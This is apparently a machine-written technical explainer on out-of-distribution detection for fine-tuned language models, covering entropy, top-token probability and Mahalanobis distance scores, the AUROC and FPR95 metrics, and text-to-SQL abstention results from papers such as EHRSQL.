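# Out-of-distribution detection for fine-tuned language models: output entropy, token probability and Mahalanobis distance

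## What counts as out of distribution, and what a detector does

Out-of-distribution detection means identifying, while a model is in use, inputs that are unlike the data it learned from. Much of the research began with image classifiers and later moved to language models, where training usually has two stages. A developer takes a general model already trained on a very large body of text (pretraining) and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples of one task (fine-tuning). The fine-tuned model does that task well, but it also answers inputs that the smaller set never covered, usually without any sign that they are unfamiliar.

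In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model called PEGASUS on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with very short summaries, and then used it to summarize articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For some of these articles, the entire summary was "All images are copyrighted". One was about a man who fled the police in Kansas City and jumped into a creek, and human raters gave its summary 0.2, the lowest mark on their scale. But the average mark was 0.62 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, against 0.70 on BBC articles, so an operator who blocked all articles from other publishers would lose many usable summaries.

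### In and out, near and far

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike that data. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an input $x$ as OOD when $p_{\text{ID}}(x) < \epsilon$, where $p_{\text{ID}}$ is the probability density of inputs from the ID source and $\epsilon$ is a small cutoff. Nobody knows this density for real text, so experimenters take one dataset as ID and another as OOD, and use the dataset each input came from as its true label.

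Labelling text as OOD because it comes from a different source can be wrong. Ren and colleagues trained an English–French translation model, and one of their OOD test sets held legal texts from a different collection. The legal texts shared 48.8% of their distinct words with the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out sentences from the training source. The model also translated the legal texts better than any other test set. It is hard to call these texts unlike the training data, so a detector that does not flag them has arguably made no mistake.

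Being OOD in this sense is different from being absent from the pretraining data. A CNN article is ordinary web text, and a model may have been trained on thousands like it before anyone fine-tuned it on the BBC. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) took LLaMA models with no fine-tuning and measured how far each text lay from a chosen ID dataset in the model's internal representation. With movie-review sentences as the ID set, the smallest model separated them from other kinds of text almost perfectly. It did equally well at separating newsgroup posts when those were the ID set and the movie reviews were among the OOD texts. The reviews went from ID to OOD because the researchers had picked a different reference set, while the model stayed the same.

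Conversely, a company's support tickets may be absent from the pretraining data and still be ID for a model that the company fine-tuned on them. Some inputs are new relative to both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* that pretraining text stops at a cut-off date while new tasks keep appearing.

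OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data. A near shift shares topic or style with the training data, and a far shift shares little of either. For the BBC summarizer, Ren and colleagues count other news publishers as near, and Reddit stories, forum threads and chat dialogues as far. They checked this by counting the short word sequences each test set shared with the BBC training data. The overlap was 7.3% for unseen BBC articles, 6.2% for CNN and the Daily Mail, 2.8% for Reddit and 1.2% for chat dialogues. Near shifts are harder to detect because they look a lot like ID data.

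The kind of shift matters as well as its size. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into semantic features, which help to predict the label, and background features, which are independent of it. A semantic shift introduces new classes, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes the source, style or domain but not the labels. For example, a sentiment classifier for film reviews might be given book reviews. Research on images usually calls this a covariate shift. Which features count as background depends on the task. The difference between films and books is irrelevant to sentiment, but it would be a semantic feature for a topic classifier.

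Which detector works better can depend on the type of shift. Arora and colleagues compared a classifier's confidence with the probability that a separate language model assigned to the input. Confidence worked better when news articles came from unseen categories, while the language model's probability worked better in 11 of their 12 tests on background shifts.

"Near" can refer to different kinds of shift. Liu and colleagues use it for a semantic shift, where inputs come from the same domain but belong to new classes, such as a question about a bank balance put to a system that learned only about transfers. The near shift from the BBC to CNN is mostly a background shift. Two results on "near-OOD" data may therefore not be comparable.

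### How a model produces an output, and where the scores come from

A language model turns an input into an output in four steps.

1. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector.
2. A stack of layers updates these vectors, mixing in information from the other tokens. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. PEGASUS has one stack that reads the input (the encoder) and another that writes the output (the decoder). LLaMA and most recent models use a single stack for both.
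3. From the latest hidden state the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell_v$ into probabilities that sum to one: $p_v = e^{\ell_v} / \sum_u e^{\ell_u}$.
4. A decoding rule chooses the next token, in the simplest case the likeliest one. That token joins the text, and the model repeats the process until it produces an end marker.

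With a vocabulary of just three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the arithmetic is the same. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens, given input $x$, is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Each token the model chooses becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the output. This is one reason Ren and colleagues think OOD inputs are more dangerous for text generators than for classifiers.

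Two of the scores use the probabilities from step 3. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens, and the maximum-entropy score is the highest entropy at any generation step. The minimum top-token probability is the lowest probability of the most likely token at any generation step. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) measures how far the hidden states from step 2 lie from those of the training data. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) subtracts from this the distance to a broad background corpus.

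| Score | Comes from | Available | More suspect when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | token probabilities | during or after writing | high |
| Minimum top-token probability | token probabilities | during or after writing | low |
| MD | hidden states | before writing, if taken on the input | high |
| RMD | hidden states | before writing, if taken on the input | high |

Computing a distance requires one vector per text, but the model produces a hidden state for each token. Ren and colleagues average the last-layer hidden states (mean pooling), using the encoder's states to get a vector for the input and the decoder's to get one for the output. Liu and colleagues use the last token's hidden state instead. The input distance has the practical advantage that a system can reject an input before generating any output.

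### A score ranks, a threshold decides

A detector combines one of these numbers, used as a score $s$, with a threshold $\lambda$. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the rule that a detector flags the input $x$ if $s(x) \geq \lambda$ and otherwise lets it through. The score ranks inputs from least to most suspect, and the threshold sets the point in that ranking at which the system acts, for instance by withholding its answer (abstention). The inequality reverses for scores where low values are suspicious, such as the minimum top-token probability.

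Researchers mostly grade the score and leave the threshold to whoever deploys it. Take ten inputs with made-up scores, six of them ID and four OOD, sorted from most to least suspect:

| Score | 9.1 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | ID | ID | ID | ID |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input scores as more suspect than a random ID input. Pairing each of the 4 OOD inputs with each of the 6 ID inputs gives 24 pairs. The OOD inputs at 9.1 and 8.4 score higher than all six ID inputs, the one at 6.5 scores higher than five, and the one at 4.1 scores higher than four. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.875. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that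 the score tends to rank ID inputs as more suspect than OOD inputs.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Accepting five of the six ID inputs would reach only 83%, so the threshold must sit just above 7.2 to include all six. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs at 6.5 and 4.1, so FPR95 is 0.50. Much of this error comes from one unusual ID input. If it had scored 4.5 instead of 7.2, FPR95 would fall to 0.25, while AUROC would rise only to 0.917.

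A detector can have a decent AUROC and still miss most OOD inputs. Hofmann and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to the inputs of a BBC summarizer to detect articles from a range of other news publishers. The AUROC was 0.86, but the FPR95 was 0.64, so a threshold that accepted 95% of the BBC articles also accepted nearly two thirds of the others.

Papers also disagree about which class to call positive, and this changes some of the numbers. Lang and colleagues describe ID as the usual positive class, whereas Ren and colleagues treat OOD as positive. AUROC is the same either way, as long as the score is reversed along with the labels, but error rates at a fixed threshold change. Arora and colleagues report a "FAR95", the share of ID inputs that a detector wrongly flags once it catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the ten inputs above, catching all four OOD inputs means flagging everything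 from 4.1 upwards, including two of the six ID inputs, which gives a FAR95 of 0.33, compared with an FPR95 of 0.50. Liu and colleagues also use a "FAR@95", but they treat OOD as negative, so theirs is the same quantity as FPR95.

### Unusual input, unsure model, wrong answer

People often want a detector so they can avoid wrong answers. A detector measures either how unusual the input is or how uncertain the model's prediction is, and people hope that this correlates with errors, though sometimes it does not.

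Arora and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier to label short movie reviews as positive or negative and then gave it Yelp reviews of local businesses. GPT-2, a general language model that they had fine-tuned on the movie reviews, told the two sets apart with an AUROC of 0.987. But the classifier was almost as confident on the Yelp reviews as on the movie reviews, and its confidence separated them with an AUROC of only 0.575. Its accuracy was also similar, at 94.4% on the Yelp reviews and 93.8% on the movie reviews. A likely reason, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) suggests for a similar result, is that Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues. A detector that flagged the Yelp reviews would have correctly identified them as OOD, but it would not have helped find the classifier's errors. The classifier also mislabelled 6.2%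 of the movie reviews, even though they were the kind it was trained on and were not unusual as a group.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that these methods measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance on hidden states measures whether the model represents the input in an atypical way, while entropy and top probability measure whether the model is uncertain between its possible outputs. Their standard example is a classifier for cats and dogs that sees an airplane. Its training gave it no reason to learn what distinguishes airplanes, so it may map the airplane onto familiar features and label it with confidence.

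Most of their experiments are on images, but one is on text. They took a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on two related datasets it had not been trained on. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs, the detector also accepted more than 90% of OOD inputs, whichever uncertainty score they used.

The objection is right about what the scores measure, but it doesn't establish how often the difference matters in practice. For far shifts it may matter little. Ren and colleagues separated chat dialogues from BBC articles with an AUROC above 0.99 using distances alone. The objection is stronger for near shifts. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, they also tried perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's output is on average under the model's own probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.424, so the summarizer tended to assign slightly higher probability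 to its output on the unfamiliar publishers than on the BBC.

Detection is difficult partly because a model can be unsure for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more training data does not remove it. Valdenegro-Toro's example is measuring a table with a ruler, where repeated readings keep varying. Similarly, an article might allow several equally good first words for its summary, and a summarizer that spreads its probability over them has made no mistake. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. A classifier that has seen a hundred dogs and one cat will do badly on cats, and more pictures of cats would fix that. At least in principle, the uncertainty on OOD inputs is epistemic.

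The token probabilities of a single model mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The standard way to separate them, which Li and colleagues set out, is to give several plausible models the same input. The entropy of their averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average of their separate entropies is the aleatoric part. The remainder is the epistemic part, which reflects how much the models' predictions differ. For example, if two models both assign probabilities of 50/50 to two tokens, the total is 0.693 (using natural logarithms) and all of it is aleatoric. If one assigns 90/10 and the other 10/90, the average is still 50/50 and the total is still 0.693, but each model's entropy is 0.325, so the epistemic part is 0.368. With just one model, there are no other predictions to compare, so this formula counts all of the entropy as aleatoric, however unusual the input is.

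Ren and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. Following earlier work on classifiers, they treat perplexity as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and distance in the hidden states as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The second label is imprecise. Li and colleagues note that epistemic uncertainty in the strict sense shrinks towards zero as ID data accumulates, because the plausible models come to agree, even though OOD inputs still exist. A distance from the training mean does not tend to vanish in this way, because more ID data only makes the estimates of the mean and spread more precise.

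## Maximum entropy and minimum top-token probability

Both token scores derive from a simple detector for classifiers. A classifier assigns a probability to each class in a fixed list, and the largest is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_k p(y=k \mid x)$. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed treating an input as suspect when this probability is low. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), that paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and its method was still hard to beat five years later.

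Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on handwritten digits and gave it random noise. Its top probability on the noise averaged 91%, which is misleading as a measure of confidence. But real digits generally got even higher top probabilities, so ranking inputs by top probability still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. They attribute the high values to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

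The model's top probability was worse at detecting OOD text that resembled the training text. In a model trained to label the part of speech of each word in the *Wall Street Journal*, it distinguished words in tweets from words in the newspaper with an AUROC of 0.80. For weblogs, which are closer to newspaper style, the AUROC was 0.61.

They also scored inputs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted probabilities from the uniform distribution. With $K$ classes, this divergence equals $\log K$ minus the entropy, so it ranks inputs the same way as negative entropy. Its results were close to those of the top probability.

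### From one prediction to a whole output

A language model makes a prediction of this kind at every step, with the vocabulary $V$ in place of the list of classes. Write $p_t(v)$ for the probability of token $v$ at step $t$, given the input and the tokens already written. The entropy at that step is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log |V|$, when all tokens are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens the maximum is 10.4 nats. An output of $T$ tokens has $T$ entropies and $T$ top probabilities, and each score keeps only the worst of them:

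$$s_{\text{ent}} = \max_{1 \le t \le T} H_t \qquad\qquad s_{\text{prob}} = \min_{1 \le t \le T} \; \max_{v \in V} p_t(v)$$

Computing the maximum entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step, while the minimum top-token probability requires only the largest one. Commercial models often return just a few probabilities per step, which is not enough to compute the entropy exactly.

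Papers use the name "MaxProb" for different scores. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) uses it for $s_{\text{prob}}$, the minimum top-token probability, and credits the formula to Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme. In *HD-NDEs* (2025), a paper on detecting false statements, "MaxProb" is the largest value of $-\log p$ among the tokens in the text, and high values are suspect. If the model always writes its likeliest token, the two scores rank outputs identically, because one is the negative logarithm of the other. The rankings can differ when the model samples at random or reads text that it did not write. Suppose the likeliest token at some step has a probability of 0.55, but the text contains a token with a probability of 0.01. For that step, $s_{\text{prob}}$ uses 0.55, while the *HD-NDEs* version uses $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$.

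### The two scores on the same output

Take an output of five tokens with these top-token probabilities:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token probability | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The minimum top-token probability is 0.55, and the mean is about 0.90. The entropy at step three depends on where the remaining 0.45 goes. If it all sits on one rival token, the entropy is

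$$-0.55 \ln 0.55 - 0.45 \ln 0.45 = 0.33 + 0.36 = 0.69$$

If it spreads evenly over 45 tokens, each gets 0.01 and the entropy is

$$-0.55 \ln 0.55 - 45 \times 0.01 \ln 0.01 = 0.33 + 2.07 = 2.40$$

Step three has the highest entropy in both cases. At step four, the entropy would be only 0.44 even if the remaining 0.03 of probability were split equally among 30,000 tokens.

The minimum top-token probability is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. The two scores can also rank outputs in opposite orders. For example, an output whose weakest step gives 0.60 to one token and 0.01 to each of 40 others is less suspect than the output with a single rival by top-token probability (0.60 against 0.55), but much more suspect by entropy (2.15 against 0.69).

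With only two options, the top probability determines the entropy. With more options, the same top probability allows a wider range of entropies. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a top probability of 0.55 allows any entropy from 0.69 to 5.36 nats. The close agreement that Hendrycks and Gimpel found on classifiers therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on generated text.

Which ordering is better depends on the task. A near tie between two column names in a database query is dangerous because one of them is probably wrong, yet its entropy is fairly low. A spread over dozens of tokens could mean that the model has no basis for choosing the next token, or that dozens of continuations would be fine.

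### Why take the worst token

The case for using maximum entropy or minimum top-token probability is clearest in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query in SQL. In *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write queries on hospital records. One test question was "what is the method for ingestion of danazol?" The model's query matched the reference query except that it gave the drug's name as "ingestion of danazol". No drug has that name, so the query was useless. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that most errors were of this type, with a wrong column, table or value in a query whose structure was sound, even when the query was long and nested.

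An average can hide such an error. If a 100-token query has a top-token probability of 0.99 at every step but one, where it is 0.30, its mean is 0.983. A query with 0.98 at every step has a slightly lower mean, so it looks worse even though it contains no doubtful token. The minimum reverses this ranking because it is 0.30 for the first query and 0.98 for the second.

Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability, reduces the effect of a single low-probability token in much the same way. If the model writes its most likely token at each step of the five-token example, the perplexity is 1.14. Five tokens with a probability of 0.875 each would have the same perplexity.

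Another reason to expect the evidence to appear in a single step is that once the model has generated a wrong column name, the rest of the query follows from it, and the later tokens can have high probabilities again.

In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2026) measured how well the mean and the product of a query's token probabilities separated correct queries from incorrect ones. They did not test the minimum. On Spider, a benchmark with mostly short queries, the product did better for all four models they tried. For GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC was 0.77 with the product and 0.68 with the mean. On BIRD, where more than four in five queries were longer than 25 tokens, the mean did better for all four models. For GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC was 0.75 with the mean and 0.72 with the product.

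Like the minimum, the product of token probabilities drops sharply when one token is improbable, so the Spider result is some support for attending to low-probability tokens. The BIRD result is harder to apply to the minimum, because the product also shrinks with every token, even probable ones. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.82 after 20 tokens and 0.37 after 100, while the minimum stays at 0.99. This shrinkage may be why the product lost on BIRD, which is the explanation Entezari Maleki and colleagues give.

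For summaries the argument is weaker altogether. One odd word rarely ruins a summary, so an average is a more natural choice there.

### Longer outputs look more suspect

The price of using an extreme is that every additional token is another chance to produce one. Suppose that on normal input each token has a 1% chance of crossing the line at which the system raises a flag, independently of the others. The chance that an output of $T$ tokens gets flagged is then

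$$1 - 0.99^T$$

If each token in a normal output independently has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one does is 18% for 20 tokens and 63% for 100 tokens. The problem remains with a stricter threshold. One that flags 5% of normal 20-token outputs will flag 23% of normal 100-token outputs, again assuming that tokens are independent.

When a system's outputs vary widely in length, the score ranks them partly by length. This can cause false alarms and also hide failures. The BBC summarizer's output for some CNN articles was "All images are copyrighted", which is so short that it had few tokens at which entropy could be high.

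Real tokens are not independent. In SQL, "ORDER" is almost always followed by "BY", and uncertainty about one column name can affect several neighbouring tokens. This dependence slows the growth, but a longer output still has more tokens that can cross the threshold.

An operator could set separate thresholds for short and long outputs, or take the maximum or minimum over smaller pieces of text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) uses the second approach to detect invented facts rather than OOD inputs. It scores each name, date or citation by the highest value among its tokens.

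### Refusing questions about hospital records

*EHRSQL* is an early example of using maximum entropy to decide when a text-to-SQL system should abstain. Lee, Hwang and colleagues asked 222 staff at a South Korean university hospital what they would want to know from patients' records. Some of the questions could not be answered from the database, such as when a patient's next visit was due or which medication to avoid during a procedure. The researchers kept these questions out of the training data and made them a third of the validation and test sets. They are OOD in that the model never trained on an unanswerable question, but they use the same hospital vocabulary as the rest.

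The researchers fine-tuned T5, an encoder–decoder model, and had the system refuse whenever the maximum entropy exceeded a threshold. They tried two ways of choosing that threshold from the validation set. One used a clustering algorithm to split the entropies into two groups and put the threshold between them. The other simply refused the third of questions with the highest entropy. These are the test results on MIMIC-III, one of their two databases:

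| Threshold | Answers given that were correct | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 95.4% |
| Between two clusters | 75.0% | 94.8% |
| 67th percentile | 88.8% | 91.1% |

With no threshold, even a perfect query writer would get only about 67% in the middle column, because a third of the questions have no correct query. Refusing the top third raised the score in that column by almost 25 points but lost about 4 points of correct answers. Results on the other database, eICU, were nearly the same.

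Two features of the test helped. The 67th percentile worked well because the researchers had deliberately made a third of the questions in both sets unanswerable. An operator usually doesn't know this proportion. The clustering method doesn't use it and let many more wrong answers through. Also, every answerable question in the test set followed a template that the model had seen in training, in different words. These questions were therefore very familiar to the model, which should keep their entropies low and make the unanswerable ones stand out.

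### When unfamiliarity and uncertainty come apart

Both scores assume that unfamiliar input makes a model unsure of its next token. The *EHRSQL* results show that this is often true, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues also print examples in which the same system is confident on unfamiliar input or unsure on familiar input.

One question was how long a certain patient's catheter procedure took, which is unanswerable because MIMIC-III does not record procedure times. The model instead wrote a query for the length of the patient's first hospital stay. The entropy stayed under the threshold, so the system returned an answer of 8.6 days. The model had apparently mapped the unfamiliar question onto one of the dataset's standard questions, the length of a hospital stay, after which every token of the query was easy to predict. The researchers call errors like this fatal for a medical system, since a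 clinician might act on the number.

The system also refused to run a correct query from the model because the entropy was too high. The user had asked how many patients had received magnesium sulfate in the same month as a period of mechanical ventilation. The query was long, with several nested parts, so it had many tokens at which the entropy could exceed the threshold.

Entropy also rises on ordinary input when there are several good ways to continue, even in SQL. "Not equal" can be written as != or <>, keywords can be in capitals or lower case, and the order of columns in a list often doesn't matter. If a model gives each form of "not equal" a probability of 0.5, its entropy is 0.69 and its top-token probability is 0.5. The model then appears seriously uncertain, even though both forms give the same result.

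Entezari Maleki and colleagues correct for this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent forms and ignoring tokens that cannot change the result, such as optional keywords. They tested each correction on BIRD by leaving it out. Counting the irrelevant tokens lowered the AUROC for spotting wrong queries by 5.7%. Treating upper and lower case as different lowered it by 3.8%, and treating synonyms such as != and <> as different lowered it by only 0.5%. These tests used the mean of the token probabilities. A harmless tie would probably distort the minimum more, since a single tie can decide the score.

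Token entropy seems to be less informative for ordinary prose, which is far less constrained than SQL. Obeso and colleagues used it to detect false answers and invented details from two Llama models. On short trivia answers, the AUROC was 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.84 for the larger one. It fell to 0.74 and 0.71 on long factual texts, and to 0.67 and 0.65 on long medical answers. They scored each name or date separately, so the total length of the text is unlikely to explain much of the drop. A plausible reason is that a long text could mention many different facts, so the entropy at a name reflects uncertainty about which fact comes next as well as about whether the name is right. These results concern false statements and bear on OOD detection only indirectly, but both kinds of uncertainty would also affect an OOD score computed from the same entropies.

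### Entropy under harder shifts

Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, tested maximum entropy on data that differed from the training data in more than whether the questions could be answered. They used *EHRSQL* and three versions of PAUQ, a cleaned-up edition of Spider. In one version, the model is tested on databases it has not seen. In another, the databases are the same, but the test queries have structures that were missing from the training data. In the third, the model is trained on short queries and tested on longer ones.

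They fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two variants of Llama 3, and scored each query by its maximum entropy. They also included a system built on GPT-4, but it did not provide probabilities for the full vocabulary, so they used its average log-probability instead. The paper's entropy formula lacks its minus sign, and the decision rule accepts high scores. Anyone who implements both as printed will judge a query by its most certain token instead of its least certain one.

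A small "selective classifier" then turned the score into a decision to answer or abstain. Somov and Tutubalina fitted it on one part of each test set and evaluated it on the rest, so it had already seen examples of the shift it would face. An operator who meets a new kind of input for the first time has no such examples. They compared a plain threshold, logistic regression and a Gaussian mixture, which models the scores of correct and incorrect queries as two overlapping bell curves. The mixture gave the best balance between catching errors and keeping correct queries. The table has its results for the larger T5 model:

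| What is new in the test set | Queries that were wrong | Wrong queries rejected (recall) | Correct queries rejected, as a share of all queries | Rejected queries that were wrong (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 29% | 82% | 44% | 35% |
| Query structures | 26% | 61% | 34% | 32% |
| Longer queries | 72% | 85% | 17% | 78% |
| Unanswerable questions (*EHRSQL*) | 29% | 92% | 9% | 75% |

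The precision column is calculated from the other columns. Somov and Tutubalina define their reported "false discovery rate" in the text as one minus precision. But they subtract it from the share of correct queries to get the share that is correct and not rejected, which only works if the rate is correct queries rejected as a share of all queries.

On new databases, the entropy score had a precision of 35%. Rejecting queries at random would have given 29%, the share of queries that were wrong, so recall alone overstates how well the detector works. The score was also hardly better than random on new structures and longer queries. On unanswerable questions, its precision was 75%, compared with 29% for random rejection.

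Abstention discarded many correct queries. On new databases, T5 wrote a correct query for 71% of the questions, but after abstention the user would have received one for only 27%. The latter figure had a standard deviation of 16 points across training runs. On new query structures, abstention rejected every correct query from one of the Llama variants.

An OOD detector should arguably flag nearly everything in the first three test sets, since all of their questions differ from the training data. But the correct queries there also come from unfamiliar inputs, so entropy rises for correct and incorrect queries alike and does little to distinguish them. In *EHRSQL*, only the answerable questions are familiar, so a score that responds to unfamiliarity also finds many of the errors.

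Calibration worsened in the same cases. Confidence estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the queries rated 80% likely to be correct are in fact correct. Raw maximum entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was not calibrated. After Somov and Tutubalina refitted the scale on the sample they had set aside, the estimates were well calibrated for the hospital questions but not for the other three test sets. Across all four, T5 remained better calibrated than Llama 3. The larger T5 model had an average squared error of 0.106 between estimate and outcome, against 0.175 for the better Llama variant. The same entropy, say 1.5 nats, can therefore correspond to different error rates for different models and data.

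Somov and Tutubalina also tested whether queries were rejected more often if they were longer or used more tables and columns. They expected both, but their plots for the T5 models showed no clear relation between rejection and either length or the number of tables and columns. This is a little reassuring about the effect of length, but they plotted only incorrect queries, and the length problem mostly concerns false alarms on correct ones.

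On the *EHRSQL* data, the selective classifiers were more likely to catch an unanswerable question than a wrong query for an answerable one. When no column in the database fits a question, the model still has to generate something in the column's place, and its probability may well spread over several poor candidates. A wrong query for an answerable question can come from an incorrect association that the model learned firmly, in which case the probability does not spread this way. The larger T5 model was the exception and caught both kinds of error well. For the other models, maximum entropy was better at detecting questions outside the training data than at detecting wrong answers to questions inside it.

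## Mahalanobis distance on hidden states, and when it ranks inputs wrongly

A fine-tuned model can assign high probability to every token it writes about an unfamiliar input, as the hospital system did for the question about a catheter procedure. The Mahalanobis distance uses hidden states instead of token probabilities, so it can still flag such an input. This only works if the hidden states of unfamiliar inputs differ from those of familiar ones. Even when they differ clearly, unfamiliar inputs can score as closer to the training data than ordinary inputs do.

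### Fitting the distance and scoring an input

An operator fits the distance once, after fine-tuning, without changing the model:

1. Run a sample of the training inputs through the model and keep the hidden states from one layer.
2. Average each input's hidden states over its tokens (mean pooling), which gives one vector $z_i$ of $d$ numbers per input.
3. Compute the mean $\mu$ of these vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The matrix has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each dimension, and the other entries record how pairs of dimensions vary together.
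4. Invert the matrix to get $\Sigma^{-1}$.

For $n$ training inputs, the mean and covariance are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \qquad\qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^{\top}$$

To score a new input, the operator computes its vector $z$ in the same way and then

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

This formula gives the squared Mahalanobis distance, which ranks inputs the same way as the distance itself. With 1,000 dimensions, computing it takes about a million multiplications, far fewer than running the model takes.

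Suppose the vectors had only two dimensions, with a mean of (0, 0), variances of 9 and 1, and no correlation. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their scores differ:

$$\mathrm{MD}(3,0) = \frac{3^2}{9} + \frac{0^2}{1} = 1 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MD}(0,3) = \frac{0^2}{9} + \frac{3^2}{1} = 9$$

A deviation of 3 is one standard deviation in the first dimension and three in the second.

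The distance also accounts for correlation. If both dimensions have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, training vectors that are high in one dimension tend to be high in the other. The point (1, 1) scores 1.1, while (1, −1) scores 10. Neither coordinate of (1, −1) is unusual, so checking each dimension separately would miss it.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the distance in a form that covers both cases. Any covariance matrix has $d$ perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors) along which the data vary without correlation. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along direction $i$, and $a_i$ the squared deviation of the new vector along it. Then

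$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{a_i}{\lambda_i}$$

In the correlated example, the variances are 1.8 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and 0.2 along the diagonal through (1, −1). Both points have a squared length of 2, and dividing by 1.8 and 0.2 gives 1.1 and 10. The score therefore gives the most weight to directions in which the training data hardly vary, which explains both its strength and several of its problems.

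The formula comes from the multivariate Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in $d$ dimensions. If the training vectors follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the negative log-density at $z$ is

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathrm{MD}(z) + \log|\Sigma| + d\,\log 2\pi\Big)$$

Only the first term in the brackets depends on $z$, so ranking inputs by MD is the same as ranking them by how improbable their vectors are. In the first example, the scores of 1 and 9 differ by 8, so the density at (3, 0) is $e^{4} \approx 55$ times the density at (0, 3). Flagging inputs with high MD therefore means flagging those with low density, as in the formal definition of OOD, but the density is of a hidden-state vector instead of a text.

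The average MD of the training vectors is exactly $d$, so a typical input to a model with 1,000-dimensional hidden states scores around 1,000. Almost no ordinary input scores near zero, because its vector would have to be close to the mean in every direction at once.

### Which states, and how many Gaussians

For a model that generates text, the operator can apply the procedure to the input or the output. Ren and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to the vectors of the training inputs and another to the vectors of the reference outputs, such as the human-written summaries in the BBC data. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AUROC was 0.651 with the input and 0.944 with the output. The researchers suggest the output did better because a poor summary, for example one that repeats itself, looks very different from a human-written one.

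Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the distance as a detector for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. In their image classifiers, earlier layers often separated OOD images better than the last one. In one test, the classifier had learned from small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the OOD images were house numbers. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the distance at the final layer let through 45% of the house numbers, while a weighted sum of the distances at all layers let through 9%. But they learned the weights from validation samples, so the method needs those as well as a mean and a covariance. According to Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, later work settled on the last layer before the logits.

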